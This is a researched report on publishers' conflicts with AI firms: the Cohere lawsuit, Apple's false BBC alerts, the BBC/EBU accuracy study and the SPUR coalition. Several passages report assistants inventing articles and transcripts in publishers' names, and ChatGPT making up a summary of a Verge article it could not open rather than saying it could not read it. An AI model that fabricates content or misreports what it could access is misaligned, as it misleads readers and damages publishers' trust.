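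Command also invented articles when web search was off. Someone asked it for a Guardian report from October 2024 about survivors returning to the site of the Nova music festival massacre in Israel. Command produced an article about a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia, Canada, and attributed it to a Guardian journalist. The article quoted a man who had died in the shooting. The publishers say such answers infringe their trademarks because readers may believe the articles are real. This claim doesn't depend on copied text, so Cohere couldn't defeat it by showing that its training was fair use.

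The publishers also argue that Cohere would be responsible even if its customers did the copying. They say the company designed Command to deliver their articles and advertised it as a way to get the latest news.

### Cohere's defence and the first ruling

Cohere asked the court to dismiss part of the case. At this stage it didn't challenge the claims about training, grounding or word-for-word copying, according to News/Media Alliance's *Judge denies Cohere motion to dismiss*. It challenged the claim about summaries, arguing that Command put facts into "new and original sentences" and copied little, if any, of the publishers' wording. It also said that the publishers' investigators had broken its terms of service to get their examples, and that no genuine user would do this. As for the invented articles, Cohere said it used newspapers' names only to identify what a user had asked for.

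Judge Colleen McMahon rejected all of these arguments on 13 November 2025 in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*. The publishers had supplied 75 examples and said 50 included verbatim copies. In one, Command reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes. McMahon also agreed with the publishers that Cohere's trademark argument would let a company put Chanel's name on handbags Chanel hadn't made.

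This was a limited victory, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiffs' account is true. McMahon decided only that the publishers could try to prove their case. On summaries, McMahon relied on examples that contained copied wording and confirmed that Cohere may republish facts, so the ruling doesn't establish that a summary in entirely new words infringes copyright.

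The publishers may need better evidence later. *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, argues that answers investigators obtained are weaker evidence than infringement in normal use. According to the blog, the judge in Getty's case recognised this too.

One prompt in the publishers' examples asked for "the full unaltered article", which few readers would type. But a simple question about Miami-Dade County's transit budget produced a complete Miami Herald article with one sentence slightly changed.

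Cohere has since filed its answer to the complaint, and fair use will probably be central to its defence over training. Under a schedule set in April 2026, both sides have until 18 December to ask for summary judgment, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026). In summary judgment, a judge decides claims without a trial because the important facts aren't in dispute. A ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before 2027.

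### Suing one developer and licensing another

The Guardian's lawsuit against Cohere was consistent with its OpenAI deal. Its 2024 statement on AI had named "permissioning, transparency and fair reward" as principles for choosing AI tools, according to Press Gazette. OpenAI agreed to pay the Guardian, and Cohere had not. At least half of the fourteen plaintiffs had licences with AI companies when they sued Cohere, including the Los Angeles Times, which had one with Perplexity.

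These licences can help the publishers in court. American judges weigh four factors in fair use cases, and the fourth is how the copying affects the market for the original work. If OpenAI pays for training, grounding and display, a developer that does the same things for free may be depriving publishers of a fee. BakerHostetler's *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* notes that the plaintiffs' detailed description of their licences matters for this reason. The publishers also say that free copying gives other companies less reason to pay.

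Critics say this argument is circular. A publisher is owed a licence fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who quoted a novel without paying would be harming the market for quotations, and no copying could be fair. Judge Vince Chhabria accepted this objection in Kadrey v. Meta, a case brought by authors over AI training, and refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm. OpenAI's payments also don't show that it thought it needed permission to train, since it may have wanted a reliable feed, paywalled archives or better relations with publishers.

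The objection is less convincing when an AI product delivers whole articles. Publishers were selling articles to business databases such as Factiva and LexisNexis long before ChatGPT, and Cohere's business customers are the kind that use those services. A company that can get Business Insider's articles from Command has less reason to subscribe to Business Insider. Losing that subscription would hurt the publisher even if no developer had ever paid to train on articles.

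There is also a market for AI summaries. Dow Jones, which owns Factiva, has agreements with more than 4,000 news outlets to use their articles for this purpose, according to Advance Local Media. This market makes it harder for Cohere to argue that its summaries couldn't cost publishers anything, though it doesn't show that every summary needs a licence.

The publishers' licences also helped their trademark claim. McMahon thought users were especially likely to trust Command's invented articles because the publishers had announced deals with other AI companies. Someone who knows the Guardian has a deal with OpenAI might reasonably assume it has one with Cohere too.

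### What a letter and a lawsuit cost

The BBC's letter cost little to prepare, since it needed only lawyers and some examples of copying. It brought the BBC's complaint international press coverage and left open the option of suing later. But Perplexity could ignore the letter and didn't have to reveal what it had copied. The threat has probably become less convincing as time has passed without a lawsuit.

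Almost 40 independent British publishers took the same first step in February 2026, sending letters of claim to several AI developers over the alleged use of books and journals in training, according to Lewis Silkin.

The encyclopedia publisher Britannica sued Perplexity in the United States in September 2025. It accuses Perplexity of copying web publishers' content, feeding it to a model and giving users answers that often repeat the content verbatim or nearly so (Britannica, 2025). The BBC could bring a similar case in the United States without having to show that any copying took place in Britain.

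But American lawsuits are slow. The deadline for summary judgment motions in the Cohere case comes 22 months after the publishers sued, and a trial and appeals could follow. Newspapers led by the New York Times were still arguing with OpenAI over evidence in July 2026, in litigation that began in 2023, according to Copyhype (2026).

The Guardian hasn't disclosed what it has spent on the case. When it welcomed McMahon's ruling, it said the result justified "the time and cost we have expended" (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*). Suing with thirteen other publishers presumably makes the case cheaper for each of them. But they also have to give Cohere internal records, including their policies on using AI in their newsrooms, which a judge ordered them to hand over in June 2026 (Weld, 2026, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*).

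A lawsuit could win far more than a letter is likely to produce. American law generally allows damages of between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 4,000 articles, that would be between $3m and $600m, although the court could treat some articles as parts of a single work. A defence of innocent infringement can lower the minimum, but Cohere hasn't raised one, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*. The publishers would share any award, and they would get nothing for training if the court found it to be fair use.

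A British court would normally try to compensate the BBC for its actual loss, often by estimating a reasonable licence fee. The BBC's lack of AI licences would be a disadvantage, because it has no price of its own to show the court. It would have to rely on other publishers' deals, and most of those prices are secret.

The Guardian's case could also end in a settlement that includes a licence. GEMA, a German music rights organisation, brought a test case over song lyrics to encourage licensing talks, according to Lewis Silkin. If Cohere settled, the Guardian might get paid without the court deciding whether the training was legal. The BBC would have no automatic share of the money, although Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named the BBC's website in 2021 as a source of the company's training text.

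## Complaints over false or altered news

An AI product can also harm a publisher by attributing a false statement to it. A licence fee doesn't correct the mistake, and copyright law is little help because the publisher never wrote the statement. The BBC had a dispute of this kind with Apple in the winter of 2024–25, and the Guardian and Sky News have had similar trouble with Microsoft and OpenAI.

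### The BBC and Apple

Apple launched its Apple Intelligence software in the UK in December 2024. One feature used AI to condense the alerts a person had missed into a single message, which seemed to come from the news organisation's own app.

Within days, a message under the BBC's name included the false statement "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione is accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson. The rest of the message correctly summarised stories about Syria and South Korea, which probably made the false part more believable. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment. In November the same feature had apparently turned a New York Times report about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

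Two more false alerts followed on 3 January 2025. One said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had only won his semi-final. The other, which reached some BBC Sport readers, falsely said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal was Brazilian and had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the original story seems to have been about a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* quotes a spokesperson calling on Apple to fix the problem "urgently".

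Apple then responded for the first time, promising an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary. Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025) reported that the update would take a few weeks. The National Union of Journalists and Reporters Without Borders both wanted Apple to remove the feature, according to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*.

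Apple responded on 16 January by suspending the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, according to Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025). It also put summaries for other apps in italics. Apple said the suspension was temporary and that it was working on improvements. The feature had also reportedly garbled headlines from Sky News and the Washington Post, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

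The BBC got a result from Apple in about a month without threatening to sue. Its later letter to Perplexity about copying has had no publicly known result. Apple's mistakes were embarrassing and easy to prove with a screenshot. Apple could also switch off a minor feature without making the iPhone much less useful, whereas Perplexity could hardly stop answering questions about the news.

Blocking crawlers would not have helped the BBC, because it had sent the headlines to its readers' phones itself. It also could not easily correct the errors, because each summary depended on which alerts a phone had received, so most people probably saw a different one. Apple didn't reveal how many complaints it got.

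### The Guardian and Sky News

In October 2023 Microsoft's news service republished a Guardian article about the death of Lilie James, a young water polo coach in Sydney. Microsoft's software placed an AI-written poll beside the article. The poll asked readers to guess whether James had died by murder, accident or suicide. According to the AI Incident Database, some readers demanded that the Guardian fire its reporter, who had nothing to do with the poll.

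Anna Bateson, the Guardian Media Group's chief executive, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to complain of distress to James's family and "significant reputational damage" to the newspaper and the journalist, Search Engine Land reported. She argued that the poll looked like the Guardian's own work, according to Neowin. Her complaint was about the poll Microsoft had added, so reproducing the article accurately would not have prevented the harm.

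In June 2025, Sky News found that ChatGPT was making up entire transcripts of *Politics at Sam and Anne's*, a podcast co-presented by its deputy political editor, Sam Coates. In *Can we trust ChatGPT despite it 'hallucinating' answers?*, Coates (2025) drew on this to warn that the chatbot seems human and eager to please.

An invented transcript is a poor basis for a copyright claim because it may copy nothing. Trademark law could be more useful, at least in the United States, where the Guardian and other publishers are using it against Cohere over invented articles.

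### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

The newest test suggests that chatbots have become fairly good at rejecting propaganda. In August 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

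*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) also found that the chatbots did better than the search engines overall, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. That matters to publishers because many of their readers use search. However, a chatbot can reject a Russian falsehood and still misquote the BBC, and the test didn't measure how accurately the answers represented publishers' articles.

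The largest study of that problem is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. It covers 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each assistant was asked to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

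Journalists from the broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They checked five things:

- whether the facts and quotations were accurate
- whether the sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added opinions that seemed to come from the broadcaster
- whether it gave enough context for a non-expert

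They rated answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "significant" meant that a mistake could materially mislead a reader. The table gives the percentage of answers with significant issues. The figures for quotations cover only answers that contained quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |
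| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% | 12% |

The assistants were much closer on accuracy, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of each one's answers. Gemini came last mainly because it often gave no direct links or named a source without linking to it. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about a third.

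Assistants did badly on fast-moving stories, for which people most need a news organisation. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, announced in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that assistants misrepresent news content in 45% of cases. This overstates the result, because an answer with no links could count towards the 45% even if every fact in it was right. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it with significant inaccuracies, which is a better figure for the publishers' complaint.

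### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC had run a smaller study on its own in December 2024 and published it the following February. It gave the same four assistants access to its website and asked them about the news. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic graded the answers for accuracy, impartiality and how they represented the BBC's work, according to Nieman Lab. They found significant issues in 51% of answers. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that Gemini did worst, with significant issues in more than 60% of its answers, followed by Copilot, ChatGPT and then Perplexity, at just over 40%.

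In the BBC's part of the later study, the overall figure fell to 37%. That fall is unlikely to be due to chance, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. Significant accuracy problems also fell, from 31% to 25%, but that change could be due to chance.

However, the two rounds differed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from easier questions. The broadcasters had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer concerned stories that were still developing. On the other hand, the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the first round, which should have made the second round harder for those assistants.

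Another weakness of both studies is that journalists judged answers about their own organisations' work. Publishers want more control over AI companies, so they have an interest in finding mistakes. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between them but didn't correct for a general dislike of AI. In the larger study, each broadcaster had to check that there was clear evidence for every significant issue, which helps, but outside graders would have been better. It would also be useful to have the same journalists grade summaries written by people, because these studies don't show how many "significant issues" they would find in a rival newspaper's account of a BBC story.

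Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting may also have affected the results. Few people ask for this, and the request may have made Gemini more likely to name a broadcaster when it had no suitable article.

AI companies have objected to such tests. When the fact-checking charity Full Fact published examples of chatbots spreading misinformation, OpenAI complained that the charity had used a connection for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT. Google said Full Fact had tested outdated Gemini models. The BBC and EBU study used the free consumer versions, so OpenAI's objection doesn't apply to it, but Google's now does because developers have replaced the models the study tested. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model before the results came out.

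The broadcasters want to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the EBU's 2025 figures. Those figures are good evidence of what publishers were complaining about before SPUR, but they don't reliably show how often today's assistants make the same mistakes.

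### Does a licence make answers more accurate?

The Guardian's licence with Microsoft clearly failed to prevent harm. Microsoft had agreed to share advertising revenue in return for republishing the newspaper's articles, but it still added the poll. This one case doesn't show whether licensed publishers generally fare better, and the BBC and EBU didn't compare publishers with and without licences.

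Their study does provide some indirect evidence. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants but lifted the blocks for the test, giving the assistants the kind of access a licence would. The assistants still made mistakes about articles they cited. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. ChatGPT said Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, although the BBC article it cited said the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. The BBC journalist who graded the answer thought it was unfair to the police.

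A licence is more likely to help when the assistant has no article or only an old one. In May 2024 Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, asked ChatGPT to summarise one of his articles. According to Willison's *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, The Verge had blocked ChatGPT from opening its pages, and ChatGPT made up a summary instead of reporting that it couldn't read the article. In the broadcasters' test, Copilot told a user that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A live feed with clear dates might have prevented that error.

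A licence probably reduces some kinds of error, but it can't stop a model from misreading or rewriting the right article. A licence may also give a publisher more power to get mistakes fixed. The Financial Times, for example, can cut off its feed under its AI licences if a company misuses its articles. The BBC has no such contract. It restored its blocks after the test, which may leave assistants relying on other sites' accounts of its reporting.

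To measure the effect of a licence properly, researchers would need to ask the same assistant about similar stories from licensed and unlicensed publishers, and have people who work for none of those publishers grade the answers.

### What publishers asked for besides payment

The broadcasters asked AI developers to cut errors and regularly publish their error rates for each language and country. They also wanted credit in an agreed format, prominent links to the original articles and more control over how assistants use their work. They preferred voluntary industry solutions but also urged regulators to consider acting. By July 2026 the EBU was calling for "enforceable accountability" for the accuracy of AI-written news, according to Advanced Television.

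Clear credit matters because trust in an AI answer and trust in the publisher it cites affect each other. A survey described in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) found that AI answers get much of their credibility from the news brands they cite. In separate BBC research cited in the BBC/EBU report, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

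But more links won't help if they lead to the wrong place. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer credited a satirical Radio France programme but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. It also treated a joke from the programme as fact. A BBC/EBU toolkit for AI developers therefore lists invented links, unverifiable claims about sources and wrong credit for syndicated articles as separate errors to fix.

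Publishers also need to find the errors, but they normally don't see the answers that users get, and journalists in the study sometimes took several hours to check a single answer. If publishers had records of which articles an assistant used, and in what kind of answer, they would at least know where to look. This is one reason usage reporting later became part of SPUR's work on standards. The records would also have to cover answers that name a publisher without using any of its articles, to include cases like the invented Sky News podcast.

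## Why separate deals left publishers in a weak position

SPUR's founders said they joined forces because of the cost of protecting their articles and the lack of common rules for using them. People who advise publishers talk more about bargaining power. A few rich companies could approach competing newspapers one at a time, and each newspaper had reason to accept an offer even if all of them would have done better by refusing. The idea that this motivated the founders is mostly inference, and it fits some of the five much better than others.

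### What the founders said

Jon Slade, then the Financial Times's chief commercial officer, called for a "kind of NATO for news" at a London media conference on 3 June 2025 (Enders Analysis, *Media and Telecoms 2025 & Beyond Conference*, 2025). According to Tobitt, Slade said publishers were spending "an enormous amount of money", and more every year, "in just trying to hold stuff back", which he thought was a good argument for collaborating much more.

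Slade's point about cost is sound, though Tobitt quotes no figure. If five publishers each learn to recognise the same disguised crawler, they pay for the same work five times. The comparison with NATO is looser, because NATO's members promise to defend one another, while SPUR leaves each publisher free to settle with AI companies on its own.

Anna Bateson of the Guardian, Anna Jones of the Telegraph and Rich Caccappolo of DMGT, the Daily Mail's owner, sat on the same panel, according to Deloitte's *View videos of our 2025 sessions*. Bateson and Jones signed SPUR's open letter with Slade nearly nine months later. DMGT joined SPUR's board only in November 2026, according to Owen (2026), *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*.

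At the 2023 conference, Bateson joined colleagues from the Telegraph, the Financial Times and Le Monde in calling for publishers to "get control" of their intellectual property. At the 2024 conference, she said the Guardian "would do a deal" with an AI company, but only on the right terms (Maher, 2024, *Guardian CEO Bateson ready to 'do a deal' with AI companies*). So three of SPUR's five founders made the same demand before any of them had announced an AI licence.

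The founders gave their official reasons for forming SPUR in an open letter of February 2026, which InPublishing's *The Guardian joins coalition* prints in full. They complained that AI developers had scraped and reused their work with "no common standards to enable permission or payment", and that this weakened the economic model behind journalism. They also worried that people would lose trust in both news and AI if they couldn't tell how AI answers were produced. Among other aims, they wanted to "reduce friction in licensing" and find gaps in the technical tools for protecting their work.

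The founders did not mention Google, falling search traffic or competition among themselves, though they may still have been considering them. They were inviting rivals to join and AI developers to cooperate, so they had little reason to publicize how weak their position was.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In August 2026, Ponsford reported that an industry source had compared Google's offers to British publishers to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In it, police offer two suspects separate deals to testify against the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but when both testify, both serve longer than if they had stayed silent.

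A source who advises large publishers on AI applied the same logic to newspapers. The source said there is "no upside to saying no" to Google, because a competitor that signs will get the cash and what little traffic there is.

In this example with invented numbers, an AI developer offers two similar newspapers, A and B, £4m a year for two years, or £8m each. Suppose each deal signed costs each newspaper £7m over the following years, because it improves the AI answers that take their readers and makes the developer less willing to pay well later. The table shows what each newspaper gains or loses compared with both refusing the offer.

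| | B refuses | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A: £0, B: £0 | A: −£7m, B: +£1m |
| **A signs** | A: +£1m, B: −£7m | A: −£6m, B: −£6m |

If B refuses, A makes £1m by signing. If B signs, A loses £6m by signing too, but would lose £7m by refusing. A is therefore better off signing either way, and so is B. But if both sign, each ends up £6m worse off than if neither had.

The trap exists only if the fee is between £7m and £14m. A fee below £7m wouldn't cover the damage a newspaper does to itself by signing, so both would refuse. A fee above £14m would cover the damage from both signatures, so both would end up better off than if neither had signed. With five newspapers and the same damage from each signature, the upper limit would be £35m, so a developer could pay each newspaper much more and still leave all of them worse off.

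In practice, the fifth publisher to sign would probably do less damage than the first, because the AI product would already have most of the stories. The last newspaper to decide would therefore gain even less by refusing. Ponsford's source made a similar point, saying that a publisher's competitors "have already caved".

### How well the dilemma fits

The example assumes that the two newspapers' articles can replace each other, so a deal signed by either one hurts both equally. This is roughly right for the supermarket closures, which every newspaper reports. It is less true of the Financial Times's specialist reporting. The Guardian's articles won't help an AI product much with a question about the bond market, so a deal signed by the Guardian might cost the Financial Times £0.5m instead of £7m. The Financial Times would then be £0.5m better off if both signed, and would face no dilemma.

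But specialist subjects aren't automatically safe from AI. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study of eight large British publishing groups for the Association of Online Publishers. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, visits from Google search fell by 23% for finance and business articles, and by 52% for how-to guides on those subjects. Visits to opinion articles rose by 4%. This suggests that AI answers can replace how-to guides much more easily than opinion articles.

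The fixed fee in the example also depends on the developer being able to do without either newspaper. If it needed one of them, that newspaper could refuse and wait for a better offer. The Financial Times might be able to do this with its paywalled archive, but it would be much harder for a general newspaper whose main stories also appear in several others.

Refusing Google's money in December 2025 would not have kept the Guardian's reporting out of AI Overviews, so signing may have cost the newspaper very little. If each signature in the example costs both newspapers £1m instead of £7m, each gains £6m when both sign.

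The Guardian and the Financial Times probably weren't in a prisoner's dilemma when they signed with Google, unless a joint refusal would have pushed regulators to act sooner. The comparison became more accurate after June 2026, when Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, required Google to offer an opt-out. Publishers willing to use it could then protect something by refusing to sign.

The dilemma also depends on the payments ending or shrinking. Ponsford's source thought that Google could win the whole consumer AI market within two years and would then have no need to pay publishers. This is a forecast, and OpenAI's renewal of its contract with Future in December 2026 is some evidence against it, at least for OpenAI. AI products need new reporting every day for grounding, so a developer that stopped paying would risk losing access to it, but only if publishers could cut it off.

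Unlike the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, who can't talk and choose only once, publishers meet regularly and choose again each time a contract comes up for renewal, so they have more chance to build trust. But competition law limits what rivals can agree, and a pact to refuse Google's offers or demand a minimum price could be illegal.

### Few buyers and many sellers

David Buttle, SPUR's project lead, told the Reuters Institute in a personal capacity that the news industry is fragmented and faces "a handful of players with endless resources". According to Ponsford's figures, Google's platforms had 36 billion page views in the UK in April 2026, more than the next 24 biggest website publishers combined, and Google took £21.5bn of British advertising spending in 2025, compared with £1.1bn for news brands and magazines.

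Madhav Chinnappa, who spent 13 years helping to manage Google's partnerships with publishers, says news makes little money for technology companies and is therefore "pretty far down" their list of priorities. This is a bigger problem for publishers than the companies' wealth, because a rich buyer may still pay well for something it needs. In *'We don't want to sleepwalk into this,' says NATO for News advocate* (Veseling and Arnould, 2026), he describes signing one publisher per country as a divide-and-conquer tactic. If AI companies want only one deal in a country, he thinks it should be a collective one.

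Denmark is a useful test of this idea because nearly all its news publishers negotiate together. Their organisation has interim agreements under which Google, Bing and three smaller search engines pay for extracts in search results, although it still disagrees with Google about the final price. It has no agreements with most of the large AI companies. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google don't dispute that they trained on Danish articles but won't pay for doing so.

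Negotiating together brought publishers some money for search extracts, where European law gives them a right to charge. It has helped them much less over AI training, where developers already have the articles and deny that they owe anything. The five British publishers would have the same problem if they only negotiated together.

The founders couldn't expect quick help from the regulator either. A month before SPUR's launch, the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding whether to act on fair terms for publishers' content.

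### Secret prices and uncounted use

Google knows what it has offered every publisher, but each publisher normally knows only its own offer. The Guardian can't easily tell whether a fee is generous or whether another newspaper got twice as much for the same rights. Published prices for other companies' deals are of little help because they vary widely and cover very different material. Chinnappa called pricing news for AI closer to an art than a science, and said there was still no credible general method for doing it.

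Secrecy can sometimes help a publisher, because a developer may pay one newspaper more if it doesn't have to offer the others the same. The Financial Times could have benefited from this, but it can't know.

Publishers also had no independent count of how often AI products used their work. A newspaper can see from its server records how often a crawler visits, but Buttle points out that AI companies increasingly keep stored copies of articles. A product could fetch the Financial Times's story about the supermarket closures once and use it to answer 10,000 questions, and the newspaper's records would show one visit. Buttle argues in *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (Tobitt, 2026) that publishers will probably lose money if the market charges for visits instead of uses.

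Without such a count, a publisher has to negotiate a flat fee blindly or trust the buyer's own figures. The CMA now requires Google to share some figures for its AI search features, but Google does the counting. No such rule existed when the Guardian and the Financial Times signed their deals.

### The cost of making a deal

Licensing takes time for both sides, and many AI companies have an easier way to get articles. *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a comment made to Digiday that companies can get publishers' articles quickly with free credits from scraping services such as Exa and Parallel, while getting permission takes considerably longer. Even a start-up willing to pay the Telegraph may therefore use a scraping service and never ask for a licence.

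Large publishers can afford the lawyers, but they still have to negotiate separately with each developer. A small developer would need separate contracts with hundreds of publishers to offer good coverage of the news. Many of those contracts would cost more to negotiate than they would be worth.

Refusing to license and going to court can cost far more. Jason Kint, who runs an American trade body for online publishers, told Ponsford that suing Google would mean "hundreds of millions of legal costs" and that very few publishers would want to do anything except sign. Google is one of the world's richest companies, so his figure is a poor guide to the cost of a case like the Guardian's against Cohere, which involves thirteen other publishers. But the cost of suing Google helps explain why it can make take-it-or-leave-it offers.

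### How much search traffic publishers have lost

Google search sent 33% fewer visits to more than 2,500 websites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data from the web analytics company Chartbeat in a Reuters Institute report, cited in The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026).

Two weeks before SPUR's launch, Arun Venkataraman, who leads Google's research partnerships with the news industry, disputed that total search referrals to websites had fallen, citing the company's internal data. He said the traffic was going to a wider range of websites, including "emerging news sources", and that charts like Chartbeat's covered only some publishers or regions (Tobitt).

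Both claims could be true, because Google can count visits to the whole web and Chartbeat only visits to its clients. But Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that over two years, search referrals fell by 60% for Chartbeat's small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. These figures don't fit the idea that readers were moving from famous newspapers to smaller publishers, because the smaller ones should then have done better.

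These figures weaken Google's explanation but don't disprove it. Chartbeat's data covers only publishers that use its software, and even the small ones have at least 1,000 page views a day, so a new one-person newsletter might not appear there. Outsiders also can't check Google's internal data. For the Guardian, though, it makes little difference whether its lost visitors are reading an AI Overview or another website.

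Publishers can lose search visits without losing as many readers. Total page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal for a year with fewer elections. More people came directly or through email and apps. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled, but chatbots still accounted for less than 1% of referrals.

The British study that Reeves describes found a smaller fall in Google referrals, of 7.1% overall and about 5% for news publishers in one quarter of 2025. Reeves calculates that referrals will halve by the third quarter of 2027 if the overall rate continues. At the news publishers' rate, halving would take about a year longer.

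One quarter is too short to support either projection, since people search for different things in winter and spring. Buttle's consulting firm carried out the study, and he helps to lead SPUR, so the researchers also had a stake in the result. Chartbeat's comparison of the same month in two different years is better evidence of a lasting fall.

Falling traffic makes a fee from Google more attractive to publishers, especially to a newspaper that needs to replace advertising income this year. It also makes a threat to leave Google's AI features more believable, because the newspaper has fewer visits left to lose. But that helps only publishers with enough direct readers to survive without Google. The Financial Times is closer to that position than the Guardian, and much closer than a small website that depends on advertising.

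### The case for signing alone

A publisher that signs its own deal gets paid without having to wait for AI developers to adopt a shared standard. The Guardian was losing money when it signed with OpenAI, and a fee of a few million pounds was worth having. A united industry might have got more later, but a better deal might also never have come.

Signing may also give a publisher some influence over AI products. The Financial Times valued the chance to work with OpenAI on product development, and Slade said that Google had recognised "the things that matter to us" in a licence. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI or Google changed as a result. A publisher's influence would probably shrink if hundreds of others signed the same contract.

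A contract can also give an AI company's use of a publisher's work a legal basis and set conditions on it, which is better than copying without conditions. One publisher told Ponsford that at least Google was talking to it and trying to establish a legal basis, while other AI companies took what they wanted. However, if the contract also stops the publisher from suing, as Google's reportedly do, the company gains legal protection, which it may value more than the articles.

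At a conference in June 2026, Louis Dreyfus, the chief executive of Le Monde, made the most direct argument for acting alone. Le Monde had licences with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta and expected to sign more that year. He asked how SPUR could help a publisher that already had direct relationships with the platforms. He also thought collective action could make publishers "less agile, less powerful", because no single publisher feels responsible for the result.

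This is a good argument for Le Monde, which OpenAI chose as its first French newspaper, but it offers little to a publisher that nobody has approached. Dreyfus's choice between separate deals and collective action is also partly a false one. ProRata's co-founder Eugene Huang said that doing both was "probably a smart move", according to Tobitt, and Chinnappa also considers them compatible. Huang's company relies on licences from publishers, so he had an interest in encouraging them to make deals.

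### Why publishers with licences joined those without

Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, answered this question at the same conference as Dreyfus. He said the founders were "organisations that can get deals" but had created SPUR because they believed it was about the future of journalism. He rejected collective licensing, saying it would "minimise the outcome". He presumably meant that a single contract for everyone would pay the strongest publishers less than they could get alone.

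CJR's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026) gives a similar explanation. It says that resistance to unpaid AI use "overrides most existing differences", even between newspapers as politically opposed as the Guardian and the Telegraph. Its author is a non-executive director of Guardian Media Group, so both accounts come from people connected to the Guardian. They may well be sincere, but commercial motives would also explain the Guardian's decision.

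The Guardian and the Financial Times had a strong interest in making other AI companies pay, because OpenAI has less reason to renew its deals with them if its competitors can copy their journalism for free. The BBC's participation helps because an AI developer that needs permission to use the Guardian's reporting but can freely copy the BBC's still has plenty of British news.

The two newspapers also knew from experience what their contracts lacked. Slade has complained about missing credit, and neither newspaper has described an independent way to check how AI products use its work. A shared standard could be in place before their Google contracts expire. At renewal, they could ask for its terms, which OpenAI or Google might refuse a single newspaper.

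The BBC and the Telegraph probably had different reasons for joining SPUR. The BBC would find it easier to defend a licence to Parliament if the terms followed an industry standard. The Telegraph was waiting for a new owner and could help set standards without committing that owner to a long contract. Sky News wanted good terms for video, which its only known AI deal didn't cover. None of the three has publicly given these reasons.

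None of the five publishers had to give up much to take part in SPUR. The Financial Times had announced its Google deal shortly before the launch, and SPUR's rules did not stop it from signing another.

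## What SPUR does that separate deals could not

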